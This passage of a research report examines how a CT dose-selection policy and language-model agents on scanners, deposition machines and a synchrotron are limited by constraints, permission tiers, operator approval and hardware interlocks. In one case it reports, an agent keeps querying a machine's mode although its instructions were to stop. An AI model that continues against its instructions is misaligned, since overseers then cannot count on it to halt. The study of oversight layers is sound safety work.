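At the other end of the scale, pt152 gets 150 mAs and a d' of 7.93. Across the study's patients, cutting the current from 150 to 25 mAs lowered d' by about 60%. That cut would give pt152 a d' of about 3.2, and the observer would have a 99% chance of being right. Under J, using six times the radiation to improve on 99% is worthwhile, but using about three times the radiation to get from 73% to 83% is not.

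This happens because J counts every point of d' equally. Extra current multiplies d' by a similar factor in most patients, so it adds the most points where the lesion is already easy to see. AEC instead gives more radiation to patients whose images would otherwise be poor. At Gulizia and colleagues' hospital, the median CTDIvol was 6.2 mGy for underweight patients and 12.3 mGy for overweight ones. When they scanned phantoms with matching doses, lesions were still less detectable in the largest one.

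One fix would be to reward the probability of a correct answer instead of d' itself. Going from 25 to 80 mAs would then raise the reward by 10 percentage points for pt163, while going from 25 to 150 mAs would raise it by about one point for pt152. Another fix would be to rule out images in which the lesion is too faint.

### A weight or a floor

Changing λ is a poor way to protect pt163. It would have to fall to about 0.10 before the 80 mAs protocol scored higher than the 25 mAs one, and that would raise the current for other patients who don't need it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) raises the same objection to weighted penalties throughout machine learning. A penalty's weight sets the rate at which a system trades one quantity for another, but not the level that either must reach. Engineers who need a particular level have to guess a weight, train the system,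 check the result and try again.

For some problems, no weight produces the best solution that meets the requirement. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, every weight leads to one of two extremes, and the best solution lies between them. CT dose is easier to handle because d' rises quickly at first and then more slowly as the current increases, so a suitable weight usually exists for any one patient. But that weight differs between patients, and Zou and colleagues applied the same one to all of them.

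A constraint can set the minimum d' directly. If the system must choose a protocol with a d' of at least 1.3, it can't use any protocol at 25 mAs for pt163, because the highest d' at that current is 0.88. The system can apply this minimum alongside J, or it can ignore J and choose the protocol that meets the minimum with the least radiation.

| Rule | pt163, lesion hard to see | pt152, lesion easy to see |
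|---|---|---|
| Highest J | 25 mAs, d' 0.88 | 150 mAs, d' 7.93 |
| Highest J with d' of at least 1.3 | 80 mAs, d' 1.37 | 150 mAs, d' 7.93 |
| Least mAs with d' of at least 1.3 | 80 mAs, d' 1.37 | 25 mAs, d' about 3.2 |

The last value for pt152 is an estimate based on the average effect of current. The middle row also relies on the assumption that d' for pt163 would not rise above about 2.5 at 150 mAs. Above that level, 150 mAs would be better than 80 mAs. The estimate from the average effect is about 2.2.

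The third rule saves the most radiation, but it depends entirely on where someone sets the minimum image quality. Tao and Lin followed this rule in training a system in which one part chooses the dose and another reconstructs the image, with the goal of using the least dose that reaches a prescribed quality. In 3,552 test cases, quality stayed close to the target. The training formula still gives dose a fixed weight, so if that weight were large enough, missing the quality target could score better than meeting it. Tao and Lin also measured quality by similarity to a high-dose image, which doesn't establish that a lesion is visible. They gave the system that same high-dose image as its input, which a real scanner would not have beforehand.

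Weighted penalties do have a practical advantage over a fixed floor on d'. *Assessment of image quality and detectability in computed tomography* compares d' values that seven laboratories calculated from the same images. For one set of images, the highest value was about 1.5 times the lowest, or more than six times the lowest with a version of the formula that models the human eye. But the laboratories agreed to within about 8% on how d' changed with dose. J divides d' by d'max, so a laboratory whose values are all 50% too high gets the same J as if they were correct. With a floor of 1.3, the same image could pass in one laboratory and fail in another, so each site would have to calibrate the floor with radiologists.

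A floor on a simpler measure, such as tube current, can also fail. *Integrating medical physics into an EMR‐based radiology feedback system for quality improvement* describes two hospitals that used the same minimum tube current. One had doubled the pitch, the speed at which the table moves through the scanner relative to the beam width, to shorten its scans. This halved its minimum dose. Radiologists reported noisy images of thin patients, and physicists traced the noise to the higher pitch. A floor on d' would have accounted for the faster table.

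Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for preferences and reserve constraints for non-negotiable requirements. By that standard, dose can stay in the score for a scan well below the threshold for skin injury, since medicine sets no dose limit for patients. A readable image is closer to a requirement.

### Is more radiation wasted on an invisible lesion?

Someone could defend J's choice for pt163. If the lesion stays hard to see even at 80 mAs, the extra radiation brings little benefit, so it makes sense to use as little as possible. Raising the dose for every difficult patient could give large people high doses for scans that still don't settle the diagnosis.

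The argument is strong, but it also applies to the 25 mAs scan. If that image can't answer the doctor's question, all of its radiation is wasted, and a report that looks clear could falsely reassure the patient. The doctor should then consider whether a CT scan is justified at all, or whether to use MRI or ultrasound instead. A policy that must choose one of 468 protocols can't recommend these alternatives.

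A minimum image quality alone can require very high currents for very large patients, so the system should also have a maximum dose. If no permitted protocol satisfies both limits, the system can refer the case to a radiologist, who decides whether the scan is worth doing. For pt163, a d' of 1.37 counts as good on Gulizia and colleagues' scale, so 80 mAs may be a reasonable dose rather than a wasted one. The comparison is loose, though, because their formula differs from Zou and colleagues'.

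### Limits of the simulation

Zou and colleagues used mAs as their measure of dose. Under the quadratic rule, moving from 100 to 140 kV at the same mAs nearly doubles the dose on an ordinary scanner, but J does not penalize this increase. The increase may be smaller in their simulator, which matched the number of photons across voltages. Zou and colleagues also held the lesion's contrast constant, although higher voltage usually reduces it. J therefore rewarded the lower noise at high voltage without penalizing the usual increase in dose or loss of contrast, and neither the best protocols nor the policy's usual choices included 100 kV.

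The same mAs also produces different organ doses in different patients. *Scout-Dose-TCM* (2025) estimates these doses from the positioning image before the scan. *Risk‐minimizing tube current and tube voltage modulation for CT*, a simulation study, adjusts current and voltage at each tube angle using effective dose, which weights each organ's dose by its sensitivity to radiation. Either measure of dose could replace the mAs term in J.

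The study tested only one task, finding liver lesions, and its protocols did not include automatic exposure control (AEC) or the reconstruction methods common on modern scanners. Slice thickness, pixel size and one property of the filter were the same in all the best protocols, so in practice the choice was narrower than the 468 available options.

No radiologist looked at the images. The best protocols had an average d' of 3.9, at which an observer comparing two images would be right more than 99% of the time. Real readers have to search a whole liver without knowing whether it contains a lesion. In *Liver Lesion Detection with Task-Specific Organ-Level Tube Current Modulation* (Medrano, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists did this with scans of 22 cancer patients. At full dose, they found about half of malignant lesions 3.7 mm across, and the detection rate reached 90% only at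 16.8 mm. The lesions and scanners differ between the studies, but the gap suggests that a d' floor set without radiologists could be much too low. Zou and colleagues say that clinical use first requires reader-calibrated thresholds, real positioning images and models of specific scanners.

### Other systems that choose settings

Medrano and colleagues used a program to calculate how the tube current should vary along each patient's body to reduce noise in the liver, while holding effective dose to 40% or 60% of the original. They added noise to the original scans to simulate the lower doses. At 60% of the dose, radiologists found 82% of malignant liver lesions, compared with 80% at full dose and 67% when the program cut the current evenly everywhere.

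This is stronger evidence than a simulated d', because radiologists read scans of real patients. But only 11 of the 22 patients had liver metastases, and the optimised images were computer-generated versions of existing scans. The method also reduces radiation by giving less to other parts of the body, so a tumour in the pelvis might be harder to see.

Wang and colleagues built the dose limit into the scan. Their policy uses a fixed number of photons in equal portions, choosing an angle for each portion, and the scan ends when no photons are left. It can repeat a useful angle but can't exceed the limit. In simulations with a limit of 1,000 photons, defects in the scanned objects stood out about twice as clearly as they did with evenly spread angles. The objects were simple shapes inspired by industrial inspection, so the result provides little evidence about patients.

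*Machine learning for optimizing mAs in KUB radiography with metal implants* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) used machine learning to predict a suitable mAs for abdominal X-rays, aiming to reduce overexposure in patients with implants. The chest CT models in *AI-Driven Prediction of Chest CT Radiation Doses* predict dose from a hospital's past scans, so they can reproduce its old dosing habits. That study had no image-quality data, so it couldn't establish that a lower predicted dose would be clinically acceptable.

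Software can also reduce dose by choosing how much of the body to scan. *TOPOS* finds the target organ on the positioning image to plan the scan range automatically. The paper cites estimates that technologists scan more than necessary in 30 to 60% of cases, often to avoid missing part of the organ.

Most hospitals still use simpler systems. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, describes commercial exposure control as mainly rule-based or built on simple models. Systems that use machine learning to recommend a whole protocol are only starting to appear on scanner consoles. Buyers may find it hard to tell which kind they have. *AI for image quality and patient safety in CT and MRI* describes several manufacturers' automatic selection systems as "allegedly" based on deep learning.

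### What US and EU regulators would require

In the US, a company selling such a policy for clinical use would need to satisfy the FDA. In its guidance on AI in medical devices, the agency asks developers to validate performance across representative populations, address bias and watch for changes in performance after release, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. Separate results by body size would have shown the gap between 97.0% and 75.3%. An FDA agenda puts the final version of this guidance on its B-list of lower-priority topics.

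A retrained policy may fail for large patients even if the previous version worked for them. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not legally binding, a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes with its application. The plan describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. A manufacturer could use the plan to commit to repeating the tests by patient size and to testing any change in λ or a d' floor.

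The EU would apply its AI Act on top of its medical device rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI in a device that requires outside assessment counts as high-risk, and the requirements include risk management, human oversight, logging and accuracy. These duties begin on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

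According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), software that merely optimises performance avoids automatic high-risk duties only if its failure poses no risk to health or safety. A manufacturer might argue that a policy for choosing CT settings fits this description, but the policy is unlikely to qualify because it can overexpose patients or hide their tumours.

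These rules may change before they take effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. Parliament is due to vote on revising the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

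## Language-model agents on scanners, deposition machines and synchrotrons

The CT policy that Zou and colleagues trained could choose only from a list of 468 protocols. A large language model generates text, so an agent built on one can write a new protocol, a recipe for a deposition machine or a program that moves magnets, and nobody can list in advance everything it might write. The agent acts by calling tools, which are operations such as reading a temperature or starting a recipe. It gets the result of each call back and continues until it has dealt with the user's request.

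A limit on a language-model agent has to apply to what the agent writes or to the tools it calls. The limit can come from a person who approves each plan, the software that runs the machine, or hardware that works the same way whoever gives the command. Developers have differed widely in how much they rely on each.

### Editing CT protocol files

Kang, Vorberg and colleagues (2025), in *Scan-do Attitude*, describe a prototype from Siemens Healthineers and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg that edits the protocol files of a Siemens CT scanner. Each file is a tree. Its branches describe the positioning image, the main scan and the image reconstructions, and each node holds parameters such as slice thickness. A technologist types a request in ordinary language, for example to remove the software that looks for lung nodules, and the agent deals with it in four stages:

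1. A router splits the request into parts and sorts each one as an addition, a modification, a deletion or something else.
2. A memory supplies a short description of each kind of node and an outline of the protocol.
3. A planner finds the relevant nodes and produces a list of exact changes, along with an explanation in plain English.
4. The technologist reviews the proposal, and a further agent then edits the file. To add something, it copies a similar node and adapts it instead of writing one from nothing.

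With GPT-4o, the scanner's software could read 83% of the edited files, but only 52% of the edits exactly matched the correct answer. The published rates are consistent with a test of 23 requests, with 19 readable files and 12 exact edits. If that inference is right, at least seven files would have loaded normally without the correct edit. GPT-4o was most accurate on modifications, at 67%, and least accurate on deletions, at 25%. Two smaller models got 26% and 39% of all edits right.

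A readable file can still be dangerous, as the Cedars-Sinai perfusion protocol was. Kang and colleagues did not measure how the wrong edits would have affected dose or image quality, and some may have been harmless.

Many errors arose because the agent had no way to look up which parameter values depend on each other. The scanner may accept a value for one parameter only while another has a particular setting. In one example with the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, the user wanted the positioning image taken from the side, with the tube on the right or left. The agent chose the wrong parameter and planned to change the direction of table travel to "lateral". It also put "Right" into a field that stores the tube current profile.

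The plain-English plan for that request proposed to set the tube position to right or left, as the user had asked. A technologist who read only the explanation could easily have approved it. Human review works here only if the reviewer knows what belongs in each field, and the study didn't test how many bad plans reviewers would catch. The prototype has no dose limit, so if a reviewer approves a bad plan, only the scanner's existing checks and overridable alerts could stop it.

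### Newer models at the console

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is long superseded, so its scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. *MedImageOSWorld* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on simulated CT, MRI and ultrasound consoles. The agents saw screenshots and used a mouse and keyboard, as a technologist would. The simulator held a model of each patient's anatomy, hidden from the agent, and used it to check whether each scan covered the right part of the body. The overall success score covered 49 tasks, with harder ones counting for more. All scores are out of 100.

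| Model | Workflow steps completed | Overall success | Success on CT tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 85.5 | 34.5 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.4 | 34.1 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best open-weight model | 74.5 | 25.0 | 1.5 or less |

The agents completed most of the steps but often scanned the wrong anatomy. In some CT tasks, the first scan had cut off part of the target. Every agent accepted the prompt to repeat the scan and then closed the study without correcting the range. On a real scanner, a repeat with the same range would double the dose and miss the same anatomy. Claude Opus 5.5 also made the opposite mistake, changing the scan in all ten of the harder kidney MRI cases where it was already correct.

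The scoring was strict in places. In 12 kidney MRI cases, Claude Opus 5.5 restored full coverage of both kidneys but was marked as failing because it had adjusted a setting other than the one at fault. The two commercial models were also tested on only five simulated patients per task. Neither the strict scoring nor the small sample accounts for the CT results, which were poor for every model.

Better feedback can make up for some of what an agent doesn't know about the device. In *Agentic MR sequence development*, Zaiss, Aly and colleagues (2026) had agents write MRI pulse sequences, the programs that time a scanner's radio pulses and magnetic fields. After each attempt, software analysed the code and reported the timing and image coverage it would produce. With this report, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus each produced a valid sequence from a single request in 5 to 15 minutes.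 A student with the same tools needed two and a half hours and five rounds of instructions. With written guidance but no report, the same models still made timing errors.

Kang and colleagues want something similar for CT, an interface through which the agent could learn what the scanner accepts. But a validation report covers only the properties someone included in it. In a second experiment, Zaiss and colleagues let agents compete to match a target image in simulation. The competition set no limit on how much the radio pulses would heat the patient's tissue, so a winning sequence was not necessarily safe to run on a person.

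On a real scanner, the manufacturer's software can supply that limit. Huo, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A closed-loop agentic research environment for MRI development within Siemens IDEA platform*, had Claude and Codex agents write sequences for a powerful research scanner at Stanford. The agents worked in Siemens's development system, which kept the company's checks on tissue heating, nerve stimulation, magnetic field gradients and hardware. Researchers chose the designs, ran the scans and gave the agents the logs. In about 12 hours of work, they and the agents replaced a two-and-a-half-minute calibration scan with a three-second one.

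Those checks can protect a patient from a bad sequence, whoever wrote it, but they don't show whether the calibration is accurate. To test accuracy, the team compared the new scan with a known answer in simulation, where the error in fluid-filled regions fell from 11% to below 0.5%. Huo also let agents generate and pursue research ideas entirely on their own, but this produced no substantive findings.

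An agent can also have a narrower job, such as choosing a stored protocol. *Automated Chest CT Protocol Selection via Large Language Model Derived Text Embeddings* (2026) describes software that selects a chest CT protocol based on the wording of the imaging request. Choosing a stored protocol avoids malformed files and impossible combinations of values, but a bad stored protocol would still harm every patient the software chose it for.

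### A control server that limits a sputtering agent

In magnetron sputtering, a plasma knocks atoms off a block of material, and the atoms settle on a nearby surface as a thin film. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to make X-ray mirrors this way. Each mirror was to have 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, each pair 6.85 nanometres thick. The thickness of a pair, called the period, sets the angle at which the mirror reflects a given wavelength, and it must be accurate to about 0.1 nanometres.

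The agent ran on Claude Fable 5.1 for every run that deposited a film. It wrote recipes in the machine's own language, with the time for each layer, and submitted them through a set of 17 tools. The tools only forward requests. Five mechanisms in the control server determine what happens to them:

1. A licence setting determines whether the agent server starts at all.
2. Each access key belongs to a tier. "Read" allows inspection, "Recipe" also allows the agent to check, upload, start and abort recipes, and "Manual" adds direct commands to devices.
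3. Two ceilings, set for the whole installation, can lower the tier of every key.
4. The server checks each incoming command against the key's tier and rejects anything above it.
5. Interlocks check commands on their way to the hardware, on the same path that serves the human operators' panels.

This agent had a Recipe key, so it could switch on a power supply only by writing a recipe that did so. This limit holds even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions. The interlocks are also independent of the agent, but they run in the same application that executes its recipes, so a fault there could affect both the interlocks and the execution of recipes. The Therac-25 had the same weakness, which hardware interlocks would have removed.

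Other rules existed only as project policy, in written instructions that the operator had to apply. They covered the power-supply mode, how fast power to the sputtering source may rise, film thickness, run length, and the need for a person to authorise a new material. The limit on how fast power rises looks like a good candidate for the server to enforce, because it can be the same whatever the film is for. Film thickness is harder to limit there, since a sensible value for one project may be wrong for the next.

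The agent also needed accurate information about the machine, which it didn't always get. The reply to a command confirmed only that the server had accepted the request, so the agent had to check separately whether anything had happened. In the first chamber run, no plasma formed, but the agent could not detect the problem because the reading from the power supplies was out of date. A person at the machine noticed and ordered the run stopped. When a fault paused a recipe, the machine closed no valves, so the gas kept flowing.

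Penkov and colleagues list 16 such defects and attribute none to the agent. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so he had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The paper lists the agent's poor decisions separately. In one case, the control software rejected three uploads because it was in local mode, and the agent kept asking whether the mode had changed, although its instructions were to stop.

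### Measuring the mirror with X-rays

To find out whether a mirror was right, a person measured its X-ray reflectivity. The instrument sends X-rays onto the mirror at a shallow angle and records how much bounces back as the angle changes. Each pair of layers reflects a little. At most angles, the reflections from different depths partly cancel, but at certain angles they reinforce each other and produce a peak. This happens when

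2d sin θ = mλ

where d is the period, θ the angle, λ the wavelength and m a whole number. With a common laboratory wavelength of 0.154 nanometres, and ignoring a small correction for refraction, a period of 6.85 nanometres puts the first peak at 0.64°. A period of 8.25 nanometres moves it to 0.53°. The later peaks, for m = 2, 3 and so on, are further apart for the two mirrors, which makes the periods easier to distinguish. Split peaks show that the period changed during the run, and fitting the whole curve gives the thickness of each layer as well.

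The agent calculated its first layer times from the laboratory's records. Each carbon layer had to be about 5.38 nanometres thick, and the recorded deposition rate was 0.0403 nanometres per second, so the agent kept the shutter open for 133 seconds. But carbon was now arriving about 30% faster than the records showed, so the layers came out about 7 nanometres thick.

After two failed mirrors, the agent received the measured thicknesses and fitted a new rule:

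thickness = rate × (time − 6.07 seconds)

The subtracted time allows for a delay at the start of each layer. The rule gave 103.55 seconds for carbon, and the next mirror passed because its period was within 3% of the target. Penkov and colleagues had set that threshold before the first deposition.

| Mirror | Recipe | Period (nm) | Difference from 6.85 nm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From laboratory records | 8.254 | 20.5% | Fail |
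| 2 | Same recipe | 8.191 | 19.6% | Fail |
| 3 | First correction | 6.695 | 2.26% | Pass |
| 4 | Second correction | 6.796 | 0.79% | Pass |

The agent's use of the measurements was impressive, but the results cover only one design, one chamber and four mirrors. The researchers planned to deposit a recipe written by a person but never did. A person who trusted the same records would probably have made the same 20% error, so the two failures show a problem with the records more than with the agent.

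### Why machine protection can't judge the coating

Opening the shutter for 133 seconds does no more harm to the machine than opening it for 104, but only one of these times produces a good mirror, and which one depends on how fast carbon is arriving that month. The server checks the format of a recipe and the safety of each command, neither of which depends on the carbon rate.

Adding a model of the film to the server might not have helped. A model using the laboratory's recorded rates would have predicted a period of 6.85 nanometres for the recipe that produced 8.25, and someone would still have had to measure a finished mirror to find the discrepancy.

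Several other errors passed the machine's checks too:

| Error | What the checks did | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| A full run with nothing in the sample holder | Let the recipe finish normally | A thickness measurement the same day |
| Mirrors with periods 20% too long | Accepted the recipe with no warnings | X-ray reflectivity |
| A ruthenium base layer of about 13 nm instead of 19.7 nm | Raised no alarm | X-ray reflectivity, after a more flexible fit |
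| Argon and nitrogen valves with their labels swapped | Relied on the same wrong labels | One of the researchers, while preparing the gas instructions |

The researchers found the swapped labels in the machine's configuration file before the agent used the real chamber. Until then, the agent had practised on an emulator, a software copy of the machine. Tests on a simulation can't reveal errors that it shares with the real system. This emulator used the same configuration file, so the agent's recipes worked perfectly on it but would have opened the wrong gas valve on the real machine.

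The measurement was also more trustworthy because the agent had no control over it or over which results counted. The agent could write only to its own project in the laboratory's electronic notebook, and a person entered every result used for scoring.

Outcome checks also miss problems. The score covered only the average period, so two mirrors passed with a base layer about a third too thin. The agent had kept the original time for that layer because it considered the fitted thickness unreliable. It used the last deposition to test ruthenium alone and confirmed the shortfall, but the experiments ended before it could try a corrected time.

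When a deposition machine makes a bad mirror, its operators discard it and lose a few hours of chamber time. If a scanner's protocol is wrong, the error may not be discovered until after a patient has received the dose. Hospitals can avoid this by testing a changed protocol on a phantom first, where a failure harms no one. A phantom scan would show a gross overdose, but a single phantom can't show how the protocol will work for patients of every size.

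### An assistant with access to a synchrotron

The Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, California, is a synchrotron, an accelerator that keeps electrons circulating in a ring so that they give off X-rays. More than 40 experimental stations, called beamlines, use those X-rays. Losing the electron beam interrupts dozens of experiments for at least half an hour. The control system has more than 230,000 process variables, which are named values such as magnet currents and temperatures, and operators may have to find the right ones under time pressure.

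*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that turns a typed request into a plan, writes the code and runs it on the accelerator. In the main example, a user asked about undulators, rows of magnets that make the electrons wiggle and emit X-rays. The gap between the rows affects the beam. The assistant had to find the largest and smallest gap each undulator had used in the past three days, change the gap from one to the other and back in 30 steps, and measure the height of the beam at each step. The plots showed that the beam was about the same size whether the gap was opening or closing, as expected.

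Preparing such an experiment by hand usually takes several hours. With the assistant it took a few minutes, which Hellert and colleagues call a saving of two orders of magnitude. That is right if the time fell from five hours to three minutes, but a fall from three hours to five minutes would be less than fortyfold. The measurement itself still takes about an hour, so if preparation used to take four hours, the whole job now takes little more than one hour instead of five.

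At the Advanced Light Source, the assistant can read and analyse data by default, but an operator must approve anything that writes to the control system. It produces its complete plan before calling any tool, and the operator can inspect both the plan and the code. But approving a script means approving everything it will do. A sweep of 30 steps in each direction changes a gap about 60 times, and the operator has to judge from the code whether all those changes are acceptable.

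Osprey, the software framework behind the assistant, can also enforce its own limits. A facility can list the variables that an agent may or may not write to, and set a permitted range for each. These limits apply even if an operator approves a bad script. However, they depend on somebody entering suitable ranges, and a range for one variable can't rule out a bad combination of values, such as the mismatched beam current and turntable position on the Therac-25.

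In the undulator experiment, the user's request also limited what the assistant could try. The assistant moved each gap only across the range that gap had covered in the previous three days, so it tried no individual gap setting that the machine hadn't recently used. The user's choice was sensible, but another user could have asked for a wider sweep.

### Lightfall and the layers beneath it

Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to safety in *Lightfall*, a control program used on one of the same facility's beamlines. Its built-in agent runs scans and builds control panels on request. The developers place the agent and its tools outside the safety envelope, the set of systems they rely on to protect people and equipment. Device controllers enforce movement limits and reject invalid commands, and independent hardware governs radiation and access to the enclosures.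 These layers block unsafe commands whether they come from the agent, a person or another program.

With this arrangement, nobody has to prove the agent is safe before using it, provided the lower layers cover every dangerous action. Developers can also replace the language model without repeating the safety case for the radiation hardware.

Lightfall adds some protection against ordinary mistakes at a higher level. The agent has only the permissions of the person who logged in. That person must answer a yes-or-no question before the agent moves a motor more than a set distance, or aborts and resets a scan. Like a CT dose alert, this question loses its value if it appears too often. A logbook records every tool call and who was responsible. Pandolfi and colleagues do not count any of these protections as a primary safety mechanism.

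A session in May 2026 shows an error that gets past the lower layers. A scientist asked for a panel to control the transfer of samples into the main chamber, and the agent matched each name in the request to a motor. It was unsure about one name and asked the scientist to check it, but it assigned another, "LL Z", to the wrong motor without warning. The scientist spotted both problems and had the agent correct them. Otherwise, a correctly labelled control would have moved the wrong part, and the device controller would have allowed any movement within that motor's limits.

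The evidence for Lightfall is still informal. Beamline scientists made 10 to 20 requests for panels, with a developer present to step in, and the researchers reported no error rate.

Large accelerators already had protective layers for AI agents to build on. In *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex*, Miceli, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) count more than 500,000 devices, settings and readings in Fermilab's control system. Machine protection is among its most common forms of automation. Most of the automation is at level 1 or below on a scale from 0 to 4, where level 1 includes scripts that steer towards a set target and level 4 needs hardly any human involvement. Experts still make most of the higher-level decisions. An agent that took over some of those decisions would be working on a machine with decades of protective engineering, which a newly built laboratory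 instrument may lack.

### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wants to make it easy to connect agents to almost any instrument. It released a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard on 27 August 2026, according to Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (2026). The standard defines a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and a device. Every driver offers the same simple commands, such as reading or setting a temperature, so an agent can use an unfamiliar device without custom software. Anthropic expects connecting a laboratory's equipment to take minutes or hours instead of weeks or months.

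The driver also contains descriptions that users write in ordinary language, either on their own or by answering an agent's questions. These might include the weight of a robot arm, which an agent can't learn from the code. The driver uses these descriptions to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and "what safety limits will be enforced".

Anthropic's announcement does not explain whether the driver or the device enforces the limits, or who checks that they are correct. A limit in the device's own controller also applies to commands that bypass the driver. A limit in the driver is easier to add to old equipment, but it depends on an accurate description. The sputtering machine's swapped valve labels show how a wrong description can mislead an agent that uses it correctly.

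Enforced limits are especially important because the agent doesn't always supervise the device. For tasks that are long or too fast for it, the agent can write a program that runs the device without further reasoning. Claude, for example, adjusted a laser beam, watched the effect through a camera, and then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that succeeds 99.3% of the time in restoring a laser to the exact frequency it needs without human help.

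Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's understanding of the physical world is limited and still requires expert oversight. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors as software bugs until researchers pointed out that foam in the protein samples was causing them. Limits on a pump or a robot arm would not have revealed the foam. Anthropic plans to develop safety evaluations with its partners during the preview and publish guidance when it makes the standard open source. Equipment without a programming interface can't use the standard yet, but the company is working with manufacturers to change that.

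### Reinforcement learning without formal guarantees

Some accelerators use reinforcement learning instead of language models. At AWAKE, an experimental accelerator at CERN, a policy with eleven controls learned to steer the beam in about half an hour of beam time. At the KARA storage ring in Karlsruhe, another policy steadies the beam, responding in 2.8 microseconds. A person can approve a sputtering recipe or a synchrotron script, but not an action that has to happen that quickly.

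The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (Anzalone, November 2026) finds that no accelerator deployment provides a formal safety guarantee, meaning a proof that the machine will stay within safe conditions under stated assumptions. Developers instead penalise unsafe behaviour, restart a training run when the policy crosses a limit, or cap the size of its actions. At AWAKE, crossing a limit ended the attempt and started a new one. This teaches a policy to avoid the limit but doesn't prove that it always will.

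Constrained training is more principled than the CT policy's fixed weight on dose, because the developer doesn't have to guess the weight. The policy is trained to maximize reward while keeping the expected total of an unwanted quantity, such as lost beam, within a fixed limit. During training, the weight on that quantity rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. However, the limit usually applies to an average, so a policy allowed an average loss of 1 unit per run could comply by losing nothing in 99 runs and 100 units in the next.

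A control barrier function works on each action. It measures the safety margin, h, which is positive while the machine is safe. For a magnet that must not overheat, h could be the number of degrees left before the limit. A filter lets an action through only if

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2 and a margin of 10 degrees, the next action must leave at least 8 degrees, and the one after that at least 80% of whatever remains. The margin can shrink towards zero but never pass it. If the policy proposes an action that fails the test, the filter can replace it with the closest one that passes, which engineers call action projection.

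The proof depends on predicting the next state accurately. Real accelerators drift, and Anzalone warns that an action can look safe in a learned model and still break a limit on the machine. When researchers tested policies on the AWAKE electron line weeks or months after training, some no longer worked because the beam responded differently to the same settings. A filter built on an old model could be wrong for the same reason. An interlock that measures the magnet's temperature and cuts the power doesn't need to predict anything, so an accelerator with a barrier function would still need one.
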